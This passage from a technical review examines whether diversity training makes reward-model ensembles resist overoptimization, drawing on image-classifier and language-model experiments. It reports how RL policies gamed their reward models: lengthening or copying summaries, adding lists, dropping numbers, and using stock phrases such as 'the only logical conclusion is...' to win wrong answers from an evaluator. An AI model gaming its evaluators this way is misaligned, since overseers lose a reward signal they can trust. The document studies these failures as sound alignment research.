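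Collusion would damage the uncertainty penalty even if the average score stayed accurate. Suppose one of two members scores every response 2 points above their average and the other scores it 2 points below. The standard deviation is always 2, and Zhai and colleagues subtract the typical standard deviation, so the penalty is zero. If the first member then scores a response 1 point lower than usual and the second scores it 1 point higher, the members disagree about that response, but their scores are only 1 point either side of the average. The standard deviation falls to 1, and the policy gets a bonus instead of a penalty.

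Function-space repulsion is less exposed to this problem. Each member still follows its own gradient, so any change that worsens its own predictions raises its loss. Jeffares and colleagues therefore classify D'Angelo and Fortuin's method as individual training with an added term, not as joint training. The one exception for reward models is constant offsets, which the Bradley–Terry loss ignores. Repulsion could widen these offsets without reducing accuracy unless the members' scores are tied to a common zero.

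### Hundreds of image ensembles

Collusion explains why one way of training for diversity fails, but Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* that encouraging diversity tends to hurt any ensemble of large classifiers. They trained 574 ensembles, most with four members, on four image datasets. They added one of four measures of how much the predictions differed to each member's ordinary loss, and varied the measure's weight to encourage or discourage diversity. The table shows how often accuracy differed from an ordinary ensemble's by more than two standard errors.

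| Diversity term | Networks | Hurt | No clear change | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | Small | 12 | 7 | 66 |
| Encouraging | Large | 82 | 38 | 14 |
| Discouraging | Small | 46 | 33 | 3 |
| Discouraging | Large | 40 | 78 | 37 |

Encouraging diversity helped most of the small networks and hurt most of the large ones. The share of large-network ensembles that got worse ranged from 50 to 72 percent, depending on the diversity measure. Discouraging diversity hurt most of the small networks, while about three quarters of the large ones did as well as before or better.

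Moderately encouraging diversity did little damage on ImageNet. Three ResNet-18 networks scored 71.5 percent with ordinary training, 71.1 percent at a strength equivalent to β = 0.5, and 70.2 percent at 0.9. Jeffares and colleagues lost 5.4 points with fully joint training of five networks of the same design. The two set-ups differ, but the results are consistent with most of the harm occurring near β = 1.

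Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to the effect of diversity training on predictions that are already confident and correct. Suppose four classifiers each give the right answer a probability of 0.99. They can differ much only if at least one gives that answer a lower probability. If one drops to 0.59, the average falls to 0.89 and the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.12. Large networks make many such confident, correct predictions. An ensemble of ResNet-50 networks gave about 55 percent of its ImageNet answers with a confidence above 0.9, and about 95 percent of those were correct. Small networks make fewer, so diversity training harms them less, and they make more mistakes that diversity might offset.

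If this account is right, training for diversity should not harm large networks whose outputs have no upper limit, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues tested this by training large image networks with squared error instead of the usual classification loss. Encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles.

Reward models resemble those squared-error networks in that their scores are unbounded, so two ensemble members with margins of 5 and 7 can move to 4 and 8 without changing their average margin. Reward models also make fewer predictions that are both confident and correct, since people often disagree about which response is better. The seven-billion-parameter models of Zhai and colleagues matched the human labels only about 70 percent of the time. A very large reward model can therefore behave like one of the small networks in the table.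 However, Abe and colleagues studied averaged probabilities and warn that their explanation may not hold for averaged scores.

### Better members or more varied ones

A developer can also get diversity without a training term by combining networks of different designs, which need not make any of them worse. Abe and colleagues built over 1,000 such ensembles from a pool of 304 trained networks, choosing members of similar quality for each. Among ensembles with equally good members, the mixed ones performed slightly better than those of a single design.

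But the quality of the members mattered far more. The best ensembles consisted of the best individual networks, even though those networks made nearly identical predictions. This was also true on CINIC-10 and ImageNet-C, two test sets whose images differ from the training images. With forests of decision trees, however, the most diverse forest performed best. As Abe and colleagues made ResNets wider or deeper, the ensembles at first became both more accurate and more diverse. Beyond a certain size, they kept improving but became less diverse.

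For reward models, this suggests spending extra compute on making the members larger instead of making them differ. Gao and colleagues had also found that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize. But the argument depends on the goal being an accurate average. If the members become almost identical, taking their minimum score or penalizing their variance gives nearly the same result as taking the mean, so conservative scoring has almost no effect.

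### Negative correlation learning on language models

In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried negative correlation learning on small language models. The models were trained on BabiStories, a collection of stories in simple language, and tested on Simple English Wikipedia, which has a similar vocabulary but very different topics. To avoid the collapse that Jeffares and colleagues describe, Yunis trained the members one after another and rewarded each new model for making predictions unlike those of a randomly chosen earlier one.

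The ordinary ensemble had a loss of 7.68 on the Wikipedia text. The three versions of negative correlation learning had losses of 7.66, 7.69 and 7.69, with margins of error of 0.01 to 0.02. Negative correlation learning neither helped nor did visible harm.

The test was hard for such small models. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, a value of 7.68 means that their predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2,200 equally likely tokens. A useful method could easily show no benefit under those conditions. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* had found clearer harm, since its diversity reward made the copies worse at prediction.

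Yunis also penalized members for having similar internal representations. This worked well for image networks. After training on ImageNet, a simple classifier for new categories reached 35.7 percent accuracy when built on the penalized ensemble, against 29.8 percent when built on an ordinary one. Language models showed no gain in any of five variants. Their representations became less similar, but their training signals for predicting the next token remained about as similar as before. Yunis concludes that the models lowered the penalty without changing what they predicted. As with learner collusion, the members became more diverse on the chosen measure but not in any useful way.

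### Accuracy or warning

Supporters of repulsion can reasonably reply to most of these results that the experiments measure an ensemble's averaged predictions, while the members of a reward ensemble also need to disagree when the policy produces something unfamiliar. A small loss of accuracy might be worth accepting for a better warning of unfamiliar inputs, a trade-off seen in D'Angelo and Fortuin's CIFAR-10 test.

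The results on shifted data give the reply only limited support. Abe and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 ensembles on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same kinds of object, and encouraging diversity hurt the large networks there too. It also made their probabilities less well calibrated on ordinary test images. Yunis changed the subject matter much more and found no benefit. So training for diversity doesn't improve accuracy just because the data is unfamiliar. But none of these tests measured whether disagreement identified the inputs the ensemble got wrong.

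One analysis by Abe and colleagues comes close to testing whether diversity training makes disagreement a better warning of error, and its result is unfavourable. For each test image, they recorded how much the members of a diversity-trained ensemble disagreed and whether an ordinary ensemble classified the image correctly. The more strongly training encouraged diversity, the more of the high-disagreement images were ones the ordinary ensemble got right, which makes disagreement a worse warning. If repulsion did the same to a reward ensemble, conservative scoring would lower the scores of many good responses. The test images were of the same kind as the training data, though, so the finding doesn't rule out that disagreement is a better warning on less familiar inputs.

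The reply is stronger when ensemble members are pushed to differ on data outside the training set. Abe and colleagues reviewed earlier methods and listed which had improved on ordinary ensembles. Four of the eleven methods that encouraged diversity on the training set did better, mostly by small amounts or on special measures. All five that used additional data to encourage diversity did better, including one designed to detect new kinds of input. Chen, Jiang and Yao (2019), in *Semisupervised Negative Correlation Learning*, also found that applying the correlation penalty to unlabelled data helped. These results fit Abe and colleagues' explanation of the harm, because a term that acts only on other inputs doesn't directly push members away from answers they have already learned correctly. It can still affect those answers indirectly, because all of a member's predictions share the same weights.

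## The view that shared errors defeat any ensemble

No scoring rule could reject response C in the earlier example, because every ensemble member overrated it. Some researchers suspect that strong optimization mostly exploits shared errors like this one. The main evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained 225 reward models. They found that ensembles helped, but documented five ways policies still exploited them.

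### A limit on what scores reveal

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that a shared error can't be detected from an ensemble's scores alone. Suppose five members all give a response a score of 4. Its true quality may be 4, or it may be 1 with every member 3 points too high. The scores, and therefore the members' disagreement, are the same in both cases. The general proof adds any amount to a response's true quality and subtracts it from every member's error, which leaves every score unchanged. Telling the cases apart requires outside information, such as a human check, or an extra assumption.

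The theorem applies to an ensemble that is already trained. Training with repulsion would produce a different ensemble, in which some members might not make the shared error, so the theorem doesn't rule out that repulsion could help.

The same paper estimated how much error real evaluators share. The average of four evaluators was only about as precise as the average of 1.5 independent ones. This figure is rough because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge. Wherever that judge scores a response too low, all four evaluators seem to score it too high, which looks like a shared error. Mistakes the judge shares with the evaluators don't show up.

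### Varying the seeds

To study how much of the similarity between ensemble members comes from the pretrained model, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a text-to-text language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Their pretrain ensembles combine five members with different pretraining seeds, and their finetune ensembles combine five members built on the same pretrained model.

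The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles accurately. For the first two, the reward models were trained on human comparisons. For the third, they were trained to predict whether one text follows from another, so the reward measured only factual consistency.

Two other models evaluated the results. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data, which agreed with 79.5 percent of the human choices on Reddit summaries, compared with 71.4 percent for the 3-billion-parameter models. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the comparisons. It judged each pair of responses eight times in each order, and the majority of those judgments determined the result. PaLM 2's evaluation matters because the larger T5 model could have learned the same mistakes as the reward models from the same labels.

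### Where the members part

On held-out data from the same source, the 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Their accuracy therefore gives a developer no reason to prefer one model to another, though they may have disagreed on some pairs.

Differences appeared once one model selected responses and the others scored its choices. The table shows average scores for the best of n Reddit summaries, using the 3-billion-parameter models.

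| Who scores the selected summary | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that selected it | 0.67 | 2.16 | 2.88 |
| Models with the same pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| Models with other pretraining seeds | 0.67 | 1.81 | 2.35 |

Some gap between the first row and the others is unavoidable, because selecting by one model's score also selects for that model's random errors. This selection effect doesn't explain why models with a different pretraining seed gave the selected outputs lower scores than models with the same seed did. When choosing from 64 summaries, two models picked the same summary 43 percent of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26 percent if they did not.

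The gaps widened as n grew, but only in proportion to the gain. At both n = 8 and n = 64, the improvement measured with models from other pretraining seeds was about 76 percent of that measured with the selecting model. That 76 percent includes both real improvement and shared error, which can't be separated using these scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked agreement during PPO by having the reward models rank five fresh responses to each prompt. Agreement fell as training went on, most with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. But if all five responses share a fault, ranking them doesn't show whether the reward models penalize it.

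### Pretrain and finetune ensembles compared

The next table gives win rates for best-of-n sampling with mean scoring, where n is 64 for Reddit summaries and 32 for assistant replies. The selected response wins if the larger T5 evaluator scores it above one from the initial policy.

| Task | Member size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
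| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretrain ensembles did best in every row, so diversity from pretraining has some benefit, but it takes a lot of compute. On summaries, five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model, which has about as many parameters as the five combined. PaLM 2 also rated both kinds of ensemble above single models, but the difference between the two kinds was significant only on summaries.

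Conservative scoring added little. With the largest members, the pretrain ensemble won 90.0 percent of comparisons under the mean, 89.5 percent when the researchers subtracted the standard deviation, and 88.3 percent under the minimum. But 64 draws give a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats, and PPO moved the policy much further. The following table shows the T5 evaluator's average score for Reddit summaries after PPO with mean scoring. The KL penalty weakens from left to right.

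| Member size | Reward | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | Single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million | Finetune ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million | Pretrain ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | Single model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million | Finetune ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million | Pretrain ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
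| 3 billion | Single model | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3 billion | Finetune ensemble | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3 billion | Pretrain ensemble | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

With the smallest members, every kind of reward led to overoptimization, and the pretrain ensemble fell to −0.96 even with the standard deviation subtracted. At the middle size, only the pretrain ensemble kept improving under the weakest penalty. At the largest size, no scores fell, and the two kinds of ensemble ended with equal scores.

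Evaluations with PaLM 2 were less favourable. Even with the largest reward models, win rates declined as the policy moved further from its starting point. Much of this decline did not appear in the T5 evaluator's scores, which is itself a sign of shared error, since that evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles.

### Five reward hacks

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the text written by policies trained against 770-million-parameter reward models. They compared a policy trained against the pretrain ensemble's mean with policies trained against its individual members, and found that five writing patterns had spread.

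| Task | What changed during PPO | The same feature in the human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Answers containing lists rose to about 50% | About 8% of preferred and of rejected answers |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | The longest stretch copied from the post doubled | Slight preference for copying |
| News summaries | Length dropped quickly | No comparisons |
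| News summaries | Far fewer numbers appeared | No comparisons |

Both news habits arise because a summary that asserts less has less to get wrong. The reward models were arguably right about accuracy, but that was all they had learned to judge, and the reward left out whether the summary was informative. A more diverse ensemble of models that judge accuracy well would prefer the same uninformative summaries. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, and pretrain ensembles were no better than finetune ensembles.

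The list example does not clearly show that every ensemble member agreed. Policies trained against three of the five members reached about 50 percent lists, as did the policy trained against the mean. If the other two members gave lists less reward, using the minimum or a variance penalty might have limited lists, but the published curves cover only the mean.

### How members come to share an error

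Eisenstein and colleagues explain shared errors as a result of extrapolation. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases near the training data but to be overconfident far from it. Optimization reaches that distant region, where all the members may extrapolate the same trend.

Suppose human comparisons cover summaries of 20 to 40 words, and longer ones in that range really are better. Five ensemble members learn that ten extra words are worth 0.090, 0.095, 0.100, 0.105 and 0.110 points. The policy then writes a summary that is 80 words too long, and the members' scores rise by 0.72 to 0.88 points for the excess. The variance of those increases is about 0.003, so a variance penalty barely reduces the reward, and taking the minimum still adds 0.72. The spread among the scores is wider than it was at 40 words, but it is tiny compared with the error.

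This explanation fits the growth in length and copying, though the researchers did not test it separately. They suggest using uncertainty estimates that reflect distance from the training data.

Shared errors also appear among models that have much less in common than five T5 runs. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* reports that, in the experiment with four evaluators from different developers, the policy found templates that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong. With a single evaluator, the policy had learned to write phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Showing that evaluator the true answer for just 1 percent of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse. Those answers are the kind of outside information that the theorem requires.

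In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models built on three families of language model. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 percent. An ensemble of all five would also have favored the overconfident answers.

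### Seeds are not repulsion

None of this tests repulsion, because Eisenstein and colleagues changed random seeds and took whatever diversity resulted. All the ensemble members shared one architecture and one source of pretraining text. The results show that incidental diversity was too small to stop these hacks, but they don't show whether deliberate diversity would also fail.

A reward model's preferences can depend a good deal on the pretrained model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as a reply to prompts such as one asking for the greatest thing ever. Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, like "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement, like "freedom". When the researchers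 trained both kinds on identical comparisons, the gap narrowed, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely close. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

One-word replies are a narrow test. Still, the members of an ensemble built entirely on Gemma would share the preference for "love" even without support from the training comparisons, and varying the fine-tuning seed would be unlikely to reveal it.

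An experiment on image classifiers shows how much deliberate diversity can differ from incidental diversity. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained networks on photographs in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land, so a rule based on the background fit the data as well as one based on the bird. They gave one network two output heads and penalized statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on unlabelled photographs, which included the missing combinations of bird and background. Rewarding disagreement alone could produce a head that reverses all of the other's answers while still relying on the background. They then labelled 16 of the photographs on which the heads disagreed most and kept the more accurate head.

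On the worst-handled combination of bird and background, an ordinary ensemble of two was 34.8 percent accurate, and using the same labels to choose its better member raised this only to 36.0 percent. The heads trained to differ reached 82.4 percent. An earlier method that makes members' gradients perpendicular reached 33.4 percent, so not every way of making members differ works.

The waterbird result is the best reason to doubt that Eisenstein and colleagues have settled whether shared errors defeat any ensemble, but it may not carry over to reward models. The waterbird task has two clear rules, and the unlabelled photographs included the cases where the rules give different answers. Lee and colleagues also chose between the learned rules using new labels, which conservative scoring doesn't have.

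### Undecided features and biased labels

Lee and colleagues note that their heads won't diverge when only one function fits the labels. Repulsion has the same limit, so whether it helps depends on which errors a policy exploits. A feature is undecided if reward models that treat it differently fit the comparisons equally well, as with the bird and the background, and repulsion can push members to disagree about it. A label bias is an unwanted preference in the comparisons themselves, so every member that fits them well has to learn it.

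Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured such preferences in 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of two responses had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. If the responses are otherwise equal, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when formatting gets a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points. A member that gives no bonus has an average loss of 0.693 on these pairs instead of 0.644. The difference per pair is small, but the posterior depends on the sum over all pairs, so with 1,000 pairs a member without the bonus is about 10²¹ times less probable than one with it.

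Repulsion that targets the posterior would therefore never put a member there. A developer could strengthen the repulsion until it did, but that would also push members away from preferences worth keeping, because the comparisons don't distinguish biases from good judgment.

Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers in the assistant task, which is evidence against a general bonus for lists, so they should not be counted among the undecided features. The reward models trained on about 22,000 comparisons. If lists turned up independently in 8 percent of answers, about 3,200 pairs contained exactly one list, and annotators chose the answer with the list about half the time. If the answers were otherwise equal, a flat one-point bonus for lists would raise the loss on those pairs from 0.69 to 0.81. The comparisons may still leave open the value of the particular lists the policy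 wrote, on prompts where no annotator had seen one. Repulsion could create disagreement about those lists.

The rewards for length and copying come partly from preferences in the data and partly from extrapolation. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and ensemble members should learn that preference. But the comparisons contain little evidence about summaries twice as long, so the reward for the extra length is mostly extrapolation, and members could in principle differ on it.

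Reward models seem to exaggerate the biases in their labels. In the same 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the response with more jargon only 54.4 percent of the time. Yet when Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to add jargon, four reward models trained on that data disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on average. Further training on examples in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature cut this disagreement by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, with almost no change in accuracy on RewardBench. Reward models with less of the bias can evidently be about as accurate, and repulsion can only help if such models exist. But the researchers knew which features to target, and repulsion would have to work without that information.

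Other biases follow the labels closely. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalized wordiness so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared responses under written principles that discourage flattering agreement with the user, but the reward fitted to its choices still gave such agreement a positive weight. The paper mentions fixing the signs of the weights in advance as one remedy, which again uses knowledge from outside the labels.

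Even a repulsion term that exposed some shared errors would leave others for the policy to exploit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to the reward for a 3-billion-parameter policy. Its responses got shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy had changed. They also prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't show whether a bias has disappeared or moved elsewhere, even if the true reward of every test response is known. A developer who added repulsion would therefore have to check the newly optimized policy's responses for unfamiliar hacks as well as known ones.

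## What to push apart, and on which inputs

Repulsion can only produce disagreement that the preference data allows. Whether it does so in a reward ensemble depends on which numbers the kernel compares, and on which prompts and responses. D'Angelo and Fortuin compared networks' raw outputs on batches of training data, but both choices are probably wrong for reward models.

### The update for preference pairs

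Let Δᵢ be member i's margin on a labelled pair, meaning its score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Bradley–Terry training pushes the chosen response's score up with strength σ(−Δᵢ) and the rejected one's down with the same strength. That strength is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.05 when the margin is 3. With repulsion added, the member moves by

θᵢ ← θᵢ + ε [ Σ σ(−Δᵢ) ∇Δᵢ + ∇ log p(θᵢ) − γ (∂gᵢ/∂θᵢ)ᵀ Σⱼ ∇k(gᵢ, gⱼ) / Σⱼ k(gᵢ, gⱼ) ].

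The first sum is over the labelled pairs, p(θᵢ) is the prior, and γ sets the strength of the repulsion. The list gᵢ holds the numbers to push apart, which come from member i's scores on the repulsion inputs. The kernel's gradient is taken with respect to gᵢ. The formula combines published parts, but nobody appears to have trained reward models with it, so the points about offsets and scale in the next two subsections are derivations rather than experimental findings.

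### Offsets

Raw scores are a poor choice for gᵢ because Bradley–Terry training leaves an additive constant undetermined for each prompt. If one member scores every response exactly three points higher than another, a kernel with h = 1 gives them a similarity of e⁻¹⁸, about 10⁻⁸, on a single pair of responses. They then count as almost perfectly diverse even though they rank all responses identically.

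An offset also weakens the push on the differences that matter. Say member A scores one response 3.25 points higher than member B does, and another response to the same prompt 2.75 points higher. Their margins differ by 0.5, which might be worth enlarging, but nearly all of the distance between the two members comes from the offset. Under the median heuristic, the push on the margin is 145 times weaker than it would be with no offset.

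Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the free constant makes the minimum and the median of an ensemble's scores meaningless. Their remedy is the centring penalty that *RewardUQ* also uses, η · (r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r))². (Their printed formula adds this term to an objective that training maximizes. That would drive the sums away from zero, so the sign has to be negative.)

They keep η small, which is enough for members that don't interact. Repulsion on raw scores would counteract the penalty. If repulsion and the penalty act on the same pair, with η = 0.01, γ = 1 and the median heuristic, two members with identical margins settle 3.4 points apart on both responses. The penalty also covers only labelled pairs, so it controls offsets on other prompts indirectly at best. Because it doesn't require labels, a developer could also apply it to the repulsion inputs.

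Repelling margins instead of scores avoids the problem. If gᵢ contains rᵢ(x, y₁) − rᵢ(x, y₂) for pairs of responses to the same prompt, offsets cancel and the two members three points apart have a similarity of 1. With more than two responses per prompt, subtracting each member's average score for that prompt also removes the offsets. The centring penalty is still necessary because conservative scoring compares the members' raw scores during policy optimization, but the repulsion no longer counteracts it.

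### Stretched scales

Members can also differ in the scale of their scores while ranking every response the same way. If one member's scores are exactly twice another's, a margin of 2 in the first is a margin of 1 in the second, and repulsion on margins would widen that gap.

Where people disagree, the loss on labelled pairs penalizes stretching the reward margin too far. If people choose the first response 73 percent of the time, the average loss is 0.58 at a margin of 1 and 0.66 at a margin of 2. Unlabelled responses have no comparable penalty.

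The damage depends on the scoring rule. Suppose one member scores a response r and another scores it 2r. Subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 1.5r − 0.125r², which peaks at r = 6 and falls back to zero at r = 12. Above that peak, the policy would learn to avoid the responses that both members rank highest. If the rule is instead to take the minimum, the result for positive scores is always the first member's score, so the ensemble works like a single reward model.

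Dividing each member's margins by their root-mean-square size over the batch removes differences in overall scale. It leaves differences in relative weight, such as when one member weights detail more than brevity and another does the reverse. The division can also erase real differences. If two members both reward length but by different amounts, their normalized margins become identical on a batch of pairs that differ only in length. A more varied batch mostly avoids this.

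Two members' rescaled margins are furthest apart when one is the exact reverse of the other. Lee and colleagues designed their heads to avoid this uninformative kind of disagreement. A kernel equal to the squared correlation between the two members' margins would be lowest at zero correlation, so it would push the members toward zero correlation rather than full reversal.

### The coin at the end of the level

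Changing the quantity being pushed apart doesn't help if the ensemble members can't differ on the inputs used. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right end during training, "go right" and "reach the coin" earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents this way and then moved the coin. The agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

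Two reward models, one for each goal, would give identical outputs on every training level, so function-space repulsion would have no difference to enlarge there, however strong it is. On a level with the coin in the middle, their outputs would differ and no recorded reward shows which is right, so repulsion could work there.

Repulsion is for ambiguities that nobody has thought of, since better data is a simpler fix for one the developer already knows about. For example, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level.

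In *$100/$50 rewards for good references* (2021), Stuart Armstrong offered cash prizes for any published neural-network design that would produce both reward functions from the game data alone. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues later tested their own design in *CoinRun* (2023). Their agent learned from levels with the coin at the end, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, for 50 time steps each and without any reward. An algorithm compared images from this exploration with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate rewards that corresponded to the two goals. A person could choose between them by looking at one image for each. Otherwise the agent maximized their average.

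| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of the two rewards | 65.4% |
| One human choice between them | 71.7% |

Half of the gain over standard training came without human help, which is encouraging for conservative scoring because it has no human choice to draw on either. But the two goals hardly conflict, since an agent can take the coin and then keep moving right. Averaging would be less useful where satisfying one reward means failing the other. The algorithm is also proprietary, so we can't credit the result to any particular way of creating disagreement.

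### Training images, other images and shuffled images

Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, made the most direct comparison of repulsion inputs. They observed that function-space repulsion often does worse than a plain ensemble, and suspected that the choice of inputs was the cause. They froze a trained image classifier and replaced its final layer with ten linear heads that repelled one another in function space. They varied only the repulsion inputs, using the training images themselves, unlabelled images from another dataset, or training images whose patches had been shuffled so that the original label no longer applied.

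The table shows how well the heads' disagreement distinguished foreign images from ordinary test images, as an AUROC averaged over ten runs. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) or CIFAR-100 (100 kinds). The foreign images were photographs of scenes and textures.

| Repulsion inputs | CIFAR-10, scenes | CIFAR-10, textures | CIFAR-100, scenes | CIFAR-100, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
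| None | 0.911 | 0.899 | 0.788 | 0.856 |
| Training images | 0.447 | 0.420 | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Shuffled patches | 0.859 | 0.874 | 0.813 | 0.902 |
| TinyImageNet (unlabelled) | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.824 | 0.904 |
| None, five full networks | 0.909 | 0.942 | 0.777 | 0.839 |

Repulsion on training images worked badly. On CIFAR-10 the result was below 0.5, meaning the heads disagreed more about ordinary photographs than about out-of-distribution images. The typical gap between the ensemble's confidence and its accuracy rose from 1.0 to 5.7 percentage points. Accuracy barely changed in any version with ten heads.

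Unlabelled images from TinyImageNet, a varied photograph collection, helped in all four columns and let ten lightweight heads match or beat five full networks. Steger and colleagues also recommend shuffled patches when no other data is available. Their results support this on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10, where detection was worse with shuffled patches than without repulsion.

Repulsion on one kind of input doesn't always improve detection of other kinds. With a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, repulsion on random noise made the heads detect noise perfectly, but their AUROC for scenes fell from 0.903 to 0.850. On CIFAR-100, repulsion on textures raised the AUROC for textures to 0.971 and slightly lowered it for scenes. If the same holds for language, pushing reward models apart on random strings of words would make them disagree about gibberish but barely increase their disagreement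 about fluent answers with invented details.

### Agreement on labels, disagreement elsewhere

Two methods from 2022 make the split between labelled and unlabelled data explicit. DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues that did so well on the waterbirds, trains several heads on a shared network by minimizing

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

L is the ordinary loss on labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabelled data, which is zero when the predictions are independent. A head could make I zero by giving every unlabelled image the same label, so the last term keeps each head's label proportions, p(ŷᵢ), close to the expected ones, p(y).

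Choosing between heads trained this way takes few labels. On the waterbirds and on a set of celebrity photographs, DivDis with four labels for the new data beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128 labels. It also detected tumours in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital with 90.4 percent accuracy, compared with 86.7 percent for the best of five other methods that used the same unlabelled images.

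Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT, which trains separate networks one after another. The first trains normally. The second fits the same labels but pays a penalty on each unlabelled input of

−log( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to the same answer. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that they would disagree if each drew its answer at random. If the first network gives an answer 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when the second also gives it 0.9, and 0.20 when the second gives it 0.1.

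Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training. If the first network has learned colour, and the unlabelled data contain all the combinations of colour and shape missing from training, the best second network uses only shape. In a matching experiment with coloured digits, an ordinary network was 12 percent accurate once colour no longer predicted the digit, while the better of two D-BAT networks reached 90 percent.

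The source of the unlabelled data mattered on harder tasks. In one, each picture of a car or truck was paired with a digit that revealed the label during training. Accuracy rose from 50 percent (chance) to 73 percent when the unlabelled pictures also showed cars and trucks, but only to 58 percent when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats. For tumours, the gain was 13 points with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 8.5 with images from another hospital. On photographs of household objects, where no single shortcut dominated, a single D-BAT network did not beat an ordinary one by more than the margin of error.

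D-BAT would transfer easily to reward models. For an unlabelled pair of responses, the probabilities p₁ and p₂ are σ of the two members' reward margins, so offsets cancel. DivDis would transfer too, though a member could satisfy the method's independence term by scoring all unlabelled responses equally. Neither adaptation appears to have a published test.

### Later tests of the two methods

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that both methods are very sensitive to the share of unlabelled examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer. D-BAT worked best when this share was zero and DivDis when it was one half, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the share moved away from each method's best value. As the share approached one, both methods did no better than guessing, because a shortcut that is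 always right on the unlabelled examples can't be distinguished from the true rule.

Their exact solution of a small example explains the difference between D-BAT and DivDis. D-BAT trains a second rule to contradict the first on every unlabelled input. If the first rule is a shortcut that is wrong on all of these inputs, the second is the true rule. If the shortcut is right on half of them, D-BAT learns a rule that always gives the opposite answer to the shortcut. DivDis learns the true rule in that case, because it trains the second rule to agree with the first on half the inputs.

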